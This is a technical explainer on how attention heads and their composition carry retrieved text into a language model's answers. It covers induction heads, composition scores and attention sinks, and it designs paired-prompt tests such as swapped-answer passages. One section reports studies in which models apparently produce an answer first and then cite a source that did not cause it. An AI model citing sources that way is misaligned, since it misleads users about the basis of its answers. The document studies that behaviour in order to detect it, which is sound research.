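# Tracing how language models use retrieved context through attention-head composition

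## Background: attention heads and answers drawn from retrieved text

Retrieval-augmented generation gives a language model information that it did not learn in training, without changing its weights. A search component, the retriever, finds passages relevant to a question in an outside collection, such as an encyclopedia or a company's files, and the system places them in the model's prompt along with the question. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to Lewis and colleagues, who paired a trained retriever with a text generator, and calls the method the default way to adapt a model to knowledge that its weights do not hold. The designer of a traditional pipeline fixes when retrieval happens, while the model in an agent-driven system chooses at run time whether to search and for what. Both designs add the retrieved passages to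 the prompt as text.

A model with a retrieved passage in its prompt still has its parametric memory, the facts it can produce from its trained weights alone. An answer can come from either source, and neither its wording nor its citations reliably show which. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, gave a 7-billion-parameter model five passages and asked who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. The researchers then pasted four words of the model's answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The answer stayed the same, but the citation moved to the cartoon. Depending on the question set, this change moved between 2.9% and 14.8% of the model's citations. The result shows that a citation can follow surface wording, but not that Ledger's name came from memory, because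 the article about him was in the prompt both times.

### The Space Needle example

The two sources are easier to tell apart when they disagree. To create such disagreements, Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025), in *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, had a language model write a short passage for each of a set of factual questions, then replaced the answer in the passage with a plausible alternative. In one passage, the Space Needle is in New York instead of Seattle.

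Suppose a model, asked without any passage which city the Space Needle is in, answers "Seattle". If it answers "New York" when the prompt includes a passage edited to give that answer, the passage is almost certainly the reason. If it still answers "Seattle", it has relied on memory instead of the passage.

### From tokens to logits

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Seattle" is usually one token and "New York" two, so the competing next tokens are "Seattle" and "New".

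The model first turns each token into a vector, its embedding. From then on every token position carries a running vector called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and every layer reads from it and adds its result back. A layer has two parts. Its attention heads carry information between positions. Its MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a small network with one hidden layer, then works on each position separately. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, write the update at layer l as

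x^l = x^(l−1) + a^l + m^l

where x^(l−1) is the incoming vector, a^l the summed output of the layer's heads and m^l the output of its MLP. GPT-2 small, an old model that circuit researchers favour because it is manageable, has 12 layers with 12 heads each and 768 numbers in the stream at every position. In large models the stream can run to tens of thousands.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by the unembedding matrix, W_U. This yields one score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a higher logit means a more probable next token. The logit difference here is the logit of "New" minus the logit of "Seattle". It is positive when the model favors the passage's answer.

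The final vector is a sum, so it is possible to ask what each component put into it. Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii (2024), in *Formulation*, a set of course notes, point out that the unembedding can move inside the sum, which gives every head and every MLP its own contribution to each logit. For a head that writes the vector h at the final position,

direct effect on the logit difference = (u_New − u_Seattle) · h

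where u_New and u_Seattle are the parts of W_U that belong to the two tokens. There are two catches. The model rescales the stream just before the unembedding, and the scale depends on everything in the stream, so the contributions are only comparable once that scale is fixed. And the formula covers only the straight route to the output. If a head matters because of what later components do with its output, its direct effect can be close to zero.

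### What one attention head does

A head does two separable jobs: it weights the available positions, and it writes something based on what is there.

The weighting is the work of the QK circuit. Let i be the position where the model is about to answer, and j the position of "New" in the passage. The head multiplies x_i by a matrix W_Q to get a query and x_j by a matrix W_K to get a key. The score is their dot product, scaled down by the square root of d, the length of the query vector:

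s_ij = (W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j) / √d

A softmax then turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and add up to one:

A_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik)

The sum runs over position i and all earlier positions, since a mask blocks later ones. Gu, Pang and colleagues give this full form in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) and note that many models also rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on the distance between the two positions.

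The weight measures how well the query at the answer position matches the key at "New", relative to how well it matches the other keys. This matters a good deal for retrieval, where prompts are long, because the same score gives a smaller weight when there are more keys. A score of 5 gives a weight of 0.88 when twenty other keys score 0, but 0.07 when two thousand do.

The OV circuit fixes what the head writes. A matrix W_V compresses the vector at each position into a short value vector, and W_O maps the result back to the full width of the stream:

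h_i = Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V x_j

An attention head applies the same fixed transformation to the vector at each position, sums the results weighted by attention, and adds the total to the residual stream at position i. Elhage and colleagues stress that the choice of source position is completely separable from what the head moves. In a copying head, the OV circuit turns the vector at "New" into an output that raises the logit of "New". A second head with exactly the same attention weights might write only the information that a place name is expected next.

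Both circuits take their input from a stream that earlier heads have already changed. One head can therefore alter where a later head attends or what it writes, which is called composition.

### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation means removing a component's output, or replacing it with an uninformative value such as its average over many prompts, to see what changes. If ablating one head changes the model's answer from "New York" to "Seattle", the original answer on that prompt relied on that head.

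Activation patching means running the model on two prompts and copying a component's output from one run into the other. Basu and colleagues, for instance, copied outputs from a run on a corrupted passage, which placed Big Sur in California, into the Space Needle run and checked how much probability the model still gave the original answer.

### Support, attention and dependence

People who say that an answer "came from the passage" may mean any of three things.

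People who say that a model's answer came from a retrieved passage may mean that the passage supports the answer, which a reader can check by comparing the two texts without using the model. They may mean that the model attended to the passage, which is a claim about the attention weights A_ij in one particular run. Or they may mean context dependence, that the answer would have been different if the passage had contained something else. This is a causal claim about a run that has not happened, so checking it requires an intervention, such as changing the passage and rerunning the model.

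In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) build the distinction into their definition of a faithful citation. The cited document must be among those retrieved, support the statement, and have causally affected it. They note that earlier evaluations mostly tested support. In their own experiment, up to 57% of citations failed the causal condition, with the model apparently answering first and finding a source afterwards. That figure is probably too high. Khan and Bhuyan object that the original test counted only answers in which the planted words reappeared, and they found the same words in 60–74% of answers with nothing planted. Their own rates are lower, but they come from a much smaller model, so the two sets of numbers are not strictly comparable.

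In the Space Needle example, some of the three claims can be true while others are false. If the model reads the unedited passage, which puts the tower in Seattle, and answers "Seattle", the passage supports the answer, and some head very likely attended to the word. But if the model still answers "Seattle" after the passage is changed to say New York, its answer never depended on which city the passage named. When passage and memory agree, either might have been enough alone (the answer is overdetermined), and attention weights from that single run can't separate their effects. With the edited passage and the answer "New York", support and dependence both hold even though the answer is false, since none of the three claims requires the answer to be true.

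### Why a high attention weight does not settle dependence

Suppose a trace shows a head that puts an attention weight of 0.8 on "New" from the answer position. That weight alone is not enough to conclude that the model is answering from the passage.

Basu and colleagues have direct evidence against that inference. In a second set of prompts, they replaced the answer in the passage with something far from it in meaning, such as a dash, which made the models answer from memory. The head that marks the answer's place in the passage still attended strongly to that place, and its attention looked much the same whether or not the models took their answer from there.

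One reason is that a head can attend to a token and write almost nothing. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) points out that the weight ignores the size of the vector it multiplies, and proposes measuring the length of the weighted vector instead. For example, a weight of 0.8 on a transformed vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.08, while a weight of 0.1 on one of length 5 contributes 0.5. Length is a better measure but still not enough, because a long vector may point in a direction that doesn't change the logits of "New" and "Seattle".

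More attention to a word may also make the model less likely to output it. Ortu and colleagues gave GPT-2 short prompts that state something false and stop just before repeating it, such as "iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model preferred the false word in 96% of 10,000 cases. Two heads in the late layers attended mainly to the false word and *lowered* its logit. When the researchers multiplied those heads' attention to the false word by five, the true answer's share rose from 4% to 50%. In a model with such heads, more attention to "New York" could make the model answer "Seattle" more often.

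Softmax weights must add up to one, so a head that finds nothing relevant must still put its weight somewhere, usually on a default token called an attention sink. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a sink as a token that draws a great deal of attention but carries little information. The sink is usually the first token of the prompt, but it can also be punctuation or a word with little meaning. Gu and colleagues counted a head as having a sink if it gave the first token more than 0.3 of its attention on average, and 99% of heads in the base version of Llama 3 8B met that threshold. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the far larger Llama 3.1 405B, almost 80% of all attention in a typical prompt went to the first token.

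Attention to the start-of-text token has very little effect. Barbero and colleagues examined a head in Gemma 7B that responds when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the start-of-text token. That token's value vector was the smallest of all, so the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream when it attends there.

Sinks can mislead a trace in two ways. The first token can become a sink even if it isn't a special marker, so if a prompt opens with the retrieved passage, the passage's first word may draw attention unrelated to its content. Adding up the attention on the passage would then wrongly include this as reading. The second error comes from rescaling the weights to sum to one within the passage, as Basu and colleagues did to measure how sharply each head focuses. After rescaling, a head that places 2% of its attention on the passage can look just as focused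 as one that places 90% there.

The amount of attention wasted also depends on the architecture, so a threshold tuned on one model may be useless on another. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that Qiu and colleagues cut attention to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8% by adding a small gate to each head's output. With a gate, however, a head can attend strongly to "New" and still contribute little because the gate is nearly closed. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b has a sink built into the softmax, an extra term that takes up weight without belonging to any token. According to *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026), this term receives 34% to 48% of the model's attention, so the weights on the actual text add up to well under one.

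Finally, later layers can outweigh a head that works correctly. Suppose the head attends to "New", copies it, and adds 2 to the logit difference. If the MLPs and heads after it subtract 3, and everything else cancels out, the model answers "Seattle". Something similar happens in real models. Ortu and colleagues found that in GPT-2 small the false word scores higher than the true one only after the fifth layer, and that the last attention block shifts the scores back towards the true word. The head's weight on "New", and even its direct effect, can be as high in a run that ends in "Seattle" as in one that ends in "New York".

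## How one attention head feeds another

Elhage and colleagues developed the idea of composition in 2021 for models with at most two layers and no MLPs. These models are too small to be useful, but their algebra is simple enough to write out in full.

### Composition through queries and keys

Take an earlier head, head 1, and a later one, head 2. Write OV1 for the matrix W_O W_V of head 1's OV circuit, and QK2 for the matrix W_Qᵀ W_K of head 2's QK circuit. By the time head 2 runs, the vector at position j is a sum:

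x_j = r_j + w_j

Here w_j is what head 1 wrote at that position and r_j is everything else, such as the token's embedding and the output of other heads. The vector x_i at the answer position splits in the same way. Head 2's attention score is x_iᵀ QK2 x_j, divided by √d, and multiplying out the two sums gives four terms:

- r_iᵀ QK2 r_j does not involve head 1.
- r_iᵀ QK2 w_j is K-composition: head 1 has changed the key at position j.
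- w_iᵀ QK2 r_j is Q-composition: head 1 has changed the query at position i.
- w_iᵀ QK2 w_j has head 1 on both sides.

Wang (2026) proves in *The Communication Map of a Transformer* that the term with head 1 on both the query and key sides is zero whenever the weights rule out either K-composition or Q-composition. A trace therefore only has to test for those two kinds of composition.

K-composition and Q-composition both change where head 2 attends. K-composition gives a position in the context a property that its own token lacks, such as "the word before this one was 'Space'". Q-composition changes which properties head 2 matches. In both cases, only score differences between positions affect attention. If head 1 raises head 2's score by 2 at every position, the softmax returns the same attention weights, so a large composition term is evidence that head 1 changes where head 2 attends only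 if the term varies across positions.

Removing head 1 slightly changes even the term that does not involve it, because heads, like the unembedding, read a rescaled copy of the stream, and the scale depends on head 1's output.

### Values and virtual heads

V-composition leaves head 2's attention weights alone and changes what the head moves. Head 2 writes Σ_j A2_ij OV2 x_j at position i, where A2 is its attention pattern. Head 1's share of this comes from putting w_j in place of x_j. If y_k is the vector that head 1 read at position k, then w_j = Σ_k A1_jk OV1 y_k, and

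Σ_j A2_ij OV2 w_j = Σ_k (A2·A1)_ik (OV2·OV1) y_k

The right-hand side has the same form as the output of a single head. Elhage and colleagues call it a virtual attention head, with attention pattern A2·A1 and weights OV2·OV1. Suppose head 2 puts 0.8 of its attention on the full stop that ends a sentence, and at that full stop head 1 puts 0.9 of its attention on "New". The virtual head then attends to "New" with a weight of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A map of head 2's attention would show the weight on the full stop but not this indirect attention to "New".

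Two heads that each attend one token back combine into a virtual head that attends two tokens back. Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that attend one token back but did not see ordinary heads that attend two back, possibly because virtual heads already do this.

When one head feeds another through its values, the two can be treated as a single head because their combined effect is still to move information. They can't be merged this way when the first head feeds the second's queries or keys, because those changes affect the output only through the softmax, which is not linear.

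The multiplication also works for a whole model, provided the attention weights stay fixed. Let H1 stand for everything the first layer's heads do to the stream and H2 for everything the second layer's heads do. Each layer adds its output to what it received, so two layers together apply

(1 + H2)(1 + H1) = 1 + H1 + H2 + H2·H1

Elhage and colleagues call this path expansion, because each term is a set of paths from the input tokens to the logits. The 1 is the direct path, which passes through no heads, H1 and H2 are the paths through one head, and H2·H1 contains the virtual heads. With 12 heads in each layer, there is 1 direct path, 24 single heads and 144 virtual heads, and the count rises steeply with depth. The expansion doesn't work through MLPs, because their activation function isn't linear either.

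### The induction head

The best-understood case of composition is the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues found in their two-layer models. It continues a sequence that has occurred before, so after "A B … A" it raises the logit of B. For example, suppose each word is one token. If a text mentions the "Space Needle" and later reaches "Space" again, the induction head raises the logit of "Needle".

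1. At the first "Needle", a previous-token head in the first layer attends one position back, to "Space". It writes a vector into the stream at "Needle" that amounts to "the token before me was 'Space'".
2. At the second "Space", an induction head in the second layer forms its query from the current token. Its QK circuit matches that query with any key that contains "the token before me was 'Space'".
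3. The key at "Needle" contains it, so the induction head attends to "Needle". This is K-composition.
4. The induction head's OV circuit copies, so the logit of "Needle" goes up.

The match depends entirely on what the previous-token head wrote at the position of "Needle", not on the word itself. Someone who looked only at the induction head's attention would see that it lands on the right word, but not why. The previous-token head might look irrelevant because it has no useful direct effect on the logits.

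The mechanism works for any tokens. Elhage and colleagues tested it on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually follow which doesn't help, and the induction heads still attended to the right places. When a token has not occurred before, these heads attend to the first position and write almost nothing, which is the sink behavior described earlier.

An induction head can also be built through Q-composition. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence of this in GPT-2, which adds a vector for each position to the stream. At the second "Space", an earlier head attends to the first "Space" and copies its position vector. The induction head's query then shifts that position forward by one, so the head attends to "Needle". A trace that tested only keys would miss this. It seems safer to test both kinds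 of composition, even in models that rotate their queries and keys. Those models add no position vectors to the stream, which in principle rules out this route, but Wang finds that their streams carry information about position anyway.

### A worked example

In this example, the context is A B C A and the model is about to predict the fifth token. For simplicity, the previous-token head responds only to A. At position 2 it reads a, the unit vector for token A, and writes p_A, a unit vector that means "the previous token was A". The later head gives a query of A and a key of p_A a score of 3, after division by √d, and gives every other query-key pair a score of 0.

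From position 4, then, the later head gives position 2 a score of 3 and the other three positions a score of 0. The softmax turns this into

e³ / (e³ + 1 + 1 + 1) = 20.1 / 23.1 = 0.87

If one removes the previous-token head, p_A disappears from the stream, all four scores are 0, and position 2 gets 0.25.

If the later head copies, it adds to each token's logit the attention that token received. With composition, B gains 0.87 and A gains 0.09 from its two positions together. Without composition, the later head's own weights are the same, but A gains 0.5 and B only 0.25, so the head raises the wrong token's logit more.

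In a 1,000-token prompt, the same score of 3 would give the right position an attention weight of only 0.02. Raising the weight back to 0.87 would require a score of about 8.8.

### Scoring a connection from the weights alone

A model with hundreds of heads has far too many pairs to examine by hand. Elhage and colleagues therefore proposed a score for each kind of composition that needs only the weights:

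Q score = ‖QK2ᵀ·OV1‖ / (‖QK2‖ ‖OV1‖)

K score = ‖QK2·OV1‖ / (‖QK2‖ ‖OV1‖)

V score = ‖OV2·OV1‖ / (‖OV2‖ ‖OV1‖)

The double bars denote the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Each score lies between 0 and 1, and it is 0 when the later head reads from none of the directions that the earlier head writes to.

In the worked example, the previous-token head reads a and writes p_A, so OV1 = p_A aᵀ. The later head has QK2 = 3 a p_Aᵀ. The product QK2 OV1 is 3 a aᵀ, which has norm 3. QK2 has norm 3 and OV1 has norm 1, so the K score is 3 / (3 × 1) = 1.0.

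The strength of the match cancels out of the K score. With a weight of 0.03 instead of 3, the score would still be 1.0, but attention on position 2 would be only 0.26, barely more than with no composition.

Next, suppose the previous-token head also writes two unrelated directions of equal size, in response to two other inputs, and the later head reads neither. The norm of OV1 rises from 1 to √3 and the product stays the same, so the K score drops to 3 / (3√3) = 0.58. Attention on position 2 is still 0.87. A head that has several functions gets a lower score for each, even if it performs each as well as before.

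Wang gives a formula that explains both results:

score² = Σ_kl α_k β_l cos² θ_kl

Here β_l is the share of the earlier head's squared strength that goes into its l-th output direction, α_k is the corresponding share for the k-th direction that the later head reads, and θ_kl is the angle between the two directions. Each head's shares sum to one, so the squared score is a weighted average of squared cosines. In the example with three output directions, one-third of the weight falls on a squared cosine of 1 and the rest on 0, so the score is the square root of 1/3, or about 0.58.

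The formula also gives the score to expect by chance. The squared coordinates of a random unit vector in the residual stream, which has d_model dimensions, add up to 1. No coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/d_model. The squared cosine between this vector and any fixed direction behaves like one of these squared coordinates, so it also averages 1/d_model. A weighted average of such terms has the same expected value, however the two heads distribute their strength. Taking the square root gives a typical chance score of about 1/√d_model, which is 0.036 at GPT-2 small's width of 768 and 0.016 at a width of 4,096, so a cutoff chosen for one model will be wrong for a wider one.

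Scores near 1 are rare in practice, because a real previous-token head has to handle thousands of different tokens. Suppose the earlier head writes 64 directions and the later head reads exactly those 64, all with equal strength. The match is perfect, but the formula gives only 1/√64 = 0.125. Heads in GPT-2 small have 64 dimensions, so a score of 0.12 there could indicate a strong connection.

### What the two-layer study found

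Elhage and colleagues computed all three scores for every pair of heads in a two-layer model and subtracted the score expected of random matrices. Most pairs scored below that baseline. In the diagram they first published, the only substantial composition was K-composition between one first-layer head, which attended mainly to the previous token, and a few second-layer heads, which were the induction heads.

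A high K score shows that two heads are connected, but not what the connection does. The eigenvalues of the matrices involved help show this, because positive eigenvalues mean, roughly, that a matrix maps tokens to themselves. An induction head needs this property in its OV circuit so that it can copy tokens, and in the part of its QK circuit that runs through the previous-token head so that it can match a token with itself. All the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues in both places.

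The diagram was wrong because the software behind it reordered the matrices in a product to save time. Cyclic reordering preserves the trace and eigenvalues of a product but can change its Frobenius norm. The incorrect norm happened to be large for the composition that induction heads use, and it filtered out other kinds. In the corrected diagram, the connection to the previous-token head is as important as before, but there is more composition around it. Mainly, two of the induction heads also depend on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens.

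Anyone writing this calculation from scratch could make the same mistake. A safe shortcut relies on two facts: the squared Frobenius norm of a matrix M is the trace of MᵀM, and cyclically reordering the matrices in a product doesn't change its trace. Wang's code uses this shortcut to score every pair of heads in GPT-2 small in about a tenth of a second.

The V scores were low, but 144 weak virtual heads might still matter in total. Elhage and colleagues tested for this by running the model several times on the same text:

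1. Run the model normally and save every attention pattern.
2. Run it again with those patterns forced. Save each head's output but add nothing to the stream, so that only the direct path reaches the logits. Record the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the text.
3. Run it again with the same patterns, this time adding the outputs saved in step 2. Those outputs came from heads that had read only the token embeddings, so the logits now include paths through one head and no longer ones. Save the new outputs and record the loss.
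4. Repeat with the outputs saved in step 3, which brings in paths through two heads.

The virtual heads' contribution, measured by the drop in loss from step 3 to step 4, was small. The test doesn't measure the effects of Q- or K-composition because the attention patterns stay fixed. Elhage and colleagues expected that virtual heads might matter more in larger models.

Later measurements partly support that caution. In GPT-2 small, Wang finds V scores clearly below chance for 65% of head pairs and clearly above it for 25%. In Pythia-6.9B, the shares are 50% and 31%. V-composition looks uncommon in both models, but a particular trace could still involve it.

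### How well the scores work in other models

The K score can miss a known connection, even in a two-layer model. In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) repeated the test on a model whose top two previous-token heads both appear to feed its top induction head. Only one of the two pairs got a high K score. Yamagiwa et al. attribute this to the weighting by strength, which lets a few strong directions dominate, and note that routine preprocessing of the weights also changes the scores. A measure that compared only the directions, regardless of strength, identified both pairs.

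Composition scores work less well in GPT-2 small. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) tested pairs of heads that earlier experiments had shown to interact, and found that they did not reliably score higher than random pairs. The paper got better results by splitting each head's matrix into 64 simple pieces, each reading one direction and writing one direction, and scoring the pieces separately. Its main example used sentences like "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", where certain heads steer a later head's attention away from "John" through Q-composition. One piece of one such head scored five standard deviations above that head's average piece. Removing the top-scoring piece from one head at a time usually weakened the steering by 7–14%. The method worked for Q- and V-composition but not for K-composition, which induction heads mainly use.

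Wang did recover K-composition in GPT-2 small using the original score. For each of the five induction heads, the earlier head with the highest K score was the same previous-token head in the model's fifth layer. The two results may be compatible, since Wang ranked the possible sources for each later head, while Merullo and colleagues compared known pairs with random ones. Someone tracing a circuit can also use a ranking to decide where to look first.

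Wang compares each head pair's score with the scores of other pairs of the same kind that are the same number of layers apart. In GPT-2 small, this leaves 1,051 of 28,512 possible connections. Comparing scores with chance is much less useful because most pairs score far from it. For K scores, 55% of pairs are at least two standard deviations above the chance level, and 34% are at least that far below it.

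Some of those connections matter. Wang sorted the connected heads into groups and disabled the group of 30 that contained the induction heads. The model lost 94.7% of its ability to predict repeated random tokens, whereas disabling random sets of 30 heads removed about 2%. Disabling only the five induction heads removed 60.8%, so other heads in the group were contributing too, even though they looked unimportant individually.

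### Induction heads in larger models

Olsson and colleagues asked whether induction heads explain most of in-context learning. They use the term to mean that tokens late in a text are easier to predict than early ones, and they measured this by comparing the loss at the 500th token with the loss at the 50th. They studied 34 models, the largest with 13 billion parameters.

This work defines induction heads by their behavior. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raises that token's logit. A head in a large model can therefore be called an induction head even if no one has traced its connection to a previous-token head.

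They rated their own evidence as follows:

| Claim about induction heads | Small models, attention only | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The causal evidence comes mostly from ablation. In small attention-only models, nearly all in-context learning seemed to come from induction heads. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their full-scale models, so they rate their evidence as causal only for models with up to six layers.

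The main evidence for large models is timing. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads appeared and in-context learning rose abruptly, from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (units of loss), during the same short period early in training. One-layer models, which can't compose heads, showed neither change. Olsson and colleagues then altered the architecture so that each key could include part of the previous token's key, which removes the need for a previous-token head. With this alteration, one-layer models went through the same change, and two-layer models went through it earlier.

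That experiment makes coincidence unlikely, at least in small models, but it does not rule out a common cause in large ones. The abrupt change could be when a model first learns to compose heads at all, and induction heads could be one of several results. Larger models have room for many other composed circuits, and Olsson and colleagues consider this the most compelling alternative. They also had only about 15 snapshots of each large model's training, so events that appear simultaneous may have happened at different times.

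*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) later reported ablations in somewhat larger models. When the researchers zeroed all induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance on an artificial sequence task, and a 3-billion-parameter model stayed above chance but did far worse than before. Zeroing the same number of other heads had little effect in any of the models. This is good causal evidence that induction heads matter for that task, which consists of learning which token follows which, but it doesn't show that they matter for answering questions about a passage.

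Induction heads are relevant to retrieval because some of them match by meaning. In the 13-billion-parameter model, Olsson and colleagues found a head that passed the test on random tokens and also attended to the corresponding word in a translation of the same sentence. Researchers have since traced a fuzzy form of induction in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model. The translation head scored 0.85 for attending to the right place in random text but only 0.20 for copying, perhaps because later layers have to process its output further. A search for heads that directly raise the answer's logit could easily miss such a head.

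### A hypothesis for the Space Needle prompt

Suppose the prompt contains the edited sentence "The Space Needle is an observation tower in New York", then the question "Which city is the Space Needle in?", and ends with "Answer:". Literal induction is not enough, because copying whatever followed an earlier colon would not produce "New". If the prompt ended with "The Space Needle is an observation tower in", an ordinary induction head could supply the answer. The mechanism found by tracing can therefore depend on how the test prompt is worded.

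For the version with a question, assume that some later head attends from the final position to the answer in the passage and carries it over. This is a retrieval head. Earlier heads could feed it in three ways, which are hypotheses to test and not findings:

- **K-composition.** An earlier head copies information about the Space Needle to the position of "New", so the key there marks this place name as the Space Needle's location. Blocking that contribution should move the retrieval head's attention away from "New".
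- **Q-composition.** An earlier head copies what the question is about to the final position, so the retrieval head's query matches the Space Needle's city and not some other detail. Blocking that should also move the attention.
- **V-composition.** An earlier head copies "New" to a later position, such as "York" or the end of the sentence, and the retrieval head reads it from there. Blocking that should leave the attention where it was and lower the logit of "New".

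Not all three kinds of composition need to be present. The token "New" is already in the stream at its own position, so a retrieval head that attends there can copy it without V-composition. K-composition may also be unnecessary if the passage mentions only one city, since the head could find it by matching any city name. Adding the sentence "The Gateway Arch is in St. Louis" would help distinguish K-composition from this simpler matching, because a head with no information about which city belongs to which landmark should divide its attention between the two cities. An earlier head's output may also reach the retrieval head only after an MLP has transformed it, which complicates the analysis.

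If K- and Q-composition both occur, their effects will not simply add. Suppose the retrieval head's score for "New" is 3 and depends entirely on one earlier head supplying the query and another supplying the matching key. Removing either earlier head eliminates all 3 points, so measuring the two effects separately and adding them would give 6.

### Connections that a prompt does not use

A composition score can suggest which earlier heads to test on this prompt, but it doesn't measure the connection's effect on the prompt. The K-composition term is r_iᵀ (QK2·OV1) u_j, where u_j is the attention-weighted mixture that the earlier head read at position j. The score measures only QK2·OV1, which is the same for every prompt, but the effect also depends on r_i and u_j, which change with the text.

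If the last token in the worked example is changed so that the context is A B C D, the weights stay the same and the K score is still 1.0. The previous-token head still writes p_A at position 2. But the query now comes from D, which matches nothing, so position 2 gets an attention weight of 0.25, as if the two heads had no connection. Conversely, a pair with a low score may depend heavily on one narrow direction that a particular prompt uses.

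Wang describes the resulting map as showing "potential connectivity, not traffic". Testing whether a retrieval head uses an earlier head's output on the Space Needle prompt requires running the model on that prompt and interfering with the connection between the two heads.

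## Designing the test: paired prompts, interventions and controls

An answer depends on the context if the model would have answered differently had the passage been different, so a test needs at least two prompts that differ in one known respect. For the Space Needle, four prompts cover the useful comparisons, and all four end with "Which city is the Space Needle in? Answer:".

| Prompt | Passage | If the model answers "Seattle" | If the model answers "New York" |
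|---|---|---|---|
| No passage | None | It knows the fact | It does not know the fact |
| True passage | The Space Needle is an observation tower in Seattle. | It may have used the passage, memory or both | It has made an error that neither source explains |
| Answer swapped | The Space Needle is an observation tower in New York. | It relied on memory | It relied on the passage |
| Subject swapped | The Gateway Arch is an observation tower in New York. | It ignored a city that belongs to something else | It copied a city without regard to the subject |

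The main test of context dependence compares the model's answers when it is given the true passage and the answer-swapped one. The passages differ only in the city they name, so any change in the answer must be due to the city.

Comparing the answer-swapped and subject-swapped prompts tests whether the model is reading the passage or copying from it indiscriminately. Both passages mention New York in the same place. Both are false, since the Gateway Arch is in St. Louis, so the two answers can't differ simply because a passage is false.

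The no-passage prompt shows whether the model knows the fact. Comparing it with the true passage shows what the passage adds, and comparing it with the subject-swapped passage shows the effect of an irrelevant text that mentions New York.

Suppose the logit difference ("New" minus "Seattle") is −4 with no passage, −2 with the subject-swapped passage and +3 with the answer-swapped passage. An irrelevant mention of New York raises the difference by 2, and linking New York to the Space Needle raises it by another 5. Someone who compared only the no-passage and answer-swapped prompts would attribute all 7 points to reading.

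Activation patching uses the same pairs. Copying a head's output from the true-passage run into the answer-swapped run tests whether the head carries the name of the city. Copying it from the subject-swapped run tests whether the head carries the link between the city and the landmark.

Patching works best when the two prompts line up token by token. Replacing "Seattle" with "New York" usually adds a token, which shifts every later token by one position. Using "Chicago" instead would usually avoid this problem. The replacement landmark should also have as many tokens as "Space Needle".

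### Swapping answers at scale

One question is not enough, because the result may depend on something peculiar to the Space Needle example. Larger sets usually come from a method that Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues described in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021). They started with Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches with answers in Wikipedia, and used software to find questions whose answer is a person, date, number, organization or place. They then replaced every mention of the answer in the passage with a random answer of the same type. In one altered passage, the United States declares war on Taiwan instead of Germany in 1917. Researchers call the resulting dataset NQ-Swap, and *AdaCAD* (2024), a paper on how models choose between context and memory, reports that it contains about 4,000 questions.

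Automatic swaps can produce flawed passages. Human raters found 84% of these substitutions fluent, compared with 98% of the original passages. When the raters marked the answer to the question themselves, they chose the expected one in 82% of the swapped passages and 91% of the originals. Some apparent failures to follow a passage are therefore caused by flaws in the passage. A swap can also leave clues to the original answer, such as a mention of Puget Sound in a text that puts the Space Needle in New York.

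Longpre and colleagues also made swaps that keep the meaning, such as "Simon Peter" for "Saint Peter". They used these swaps to test how stable the answers were, but the same method can test whether an answer depends on the passage without making the passage false. If the true passage calls Seattle "the Emerald City" and the model answers "the Emerald City", the wording very likely came from the passage.

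### Filtering for facts the model knows

A model can only choose between passage and memory if its memory holds an answer. Longpre and colleagues kept the questions that a model answered correctly with the original passage, then calculated a memorization ratio on the swapped passages:

M_R = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

Here p_o is the share of cases in which the model still gives the original answer, and p_s is the share in which it gives the substitute. Their models had trained on many of the same questions. For other models the filter is too weak, because a model that answers correctly with the passage may not be able to answer without it.

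*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) shows why a test needs a control without the added context. The study gave 31 models short false statements followed by questions. Some smaller models almost never answered from memory when asked who wrote a book. But even without a false statement, GPT-2 and the Pythia models (an open family that comes in many sizes) with up to 2.8 billion parameters named the right author 0% of the time. They had no correct answer to recall, so their low rate of answering from memory isn't evidence that they read the context faithfully.

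A better filter is to keep only the facts that the model answers correctly on the no-passage prompt, such as "Seattle" for the Space Needle. This filter keeps a different set of facts for each model, so a comparison between models should use only the facts that pass for all of them. The results also apply only to facts that the model can recall, while real systems use retrieval mostly for facts that it can't. A model that gives little weight to a passage about the Space Needle may still rely completely on a passage about last week's sales figures.

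Filtering again to keep only the prompts on which the model follows the swapped passage is reasonable when searching for the heads responsible, but the remaining data can't be used to estimate how often the model follows passages.

The memorization ratio also excludes answers that match neither source. A model with 10% original and 30% substitute answers has the same ratio, 0.25, as one with 20% and 60%, although the first gives some other answer 60% of the time. Reporting all three shares is better.

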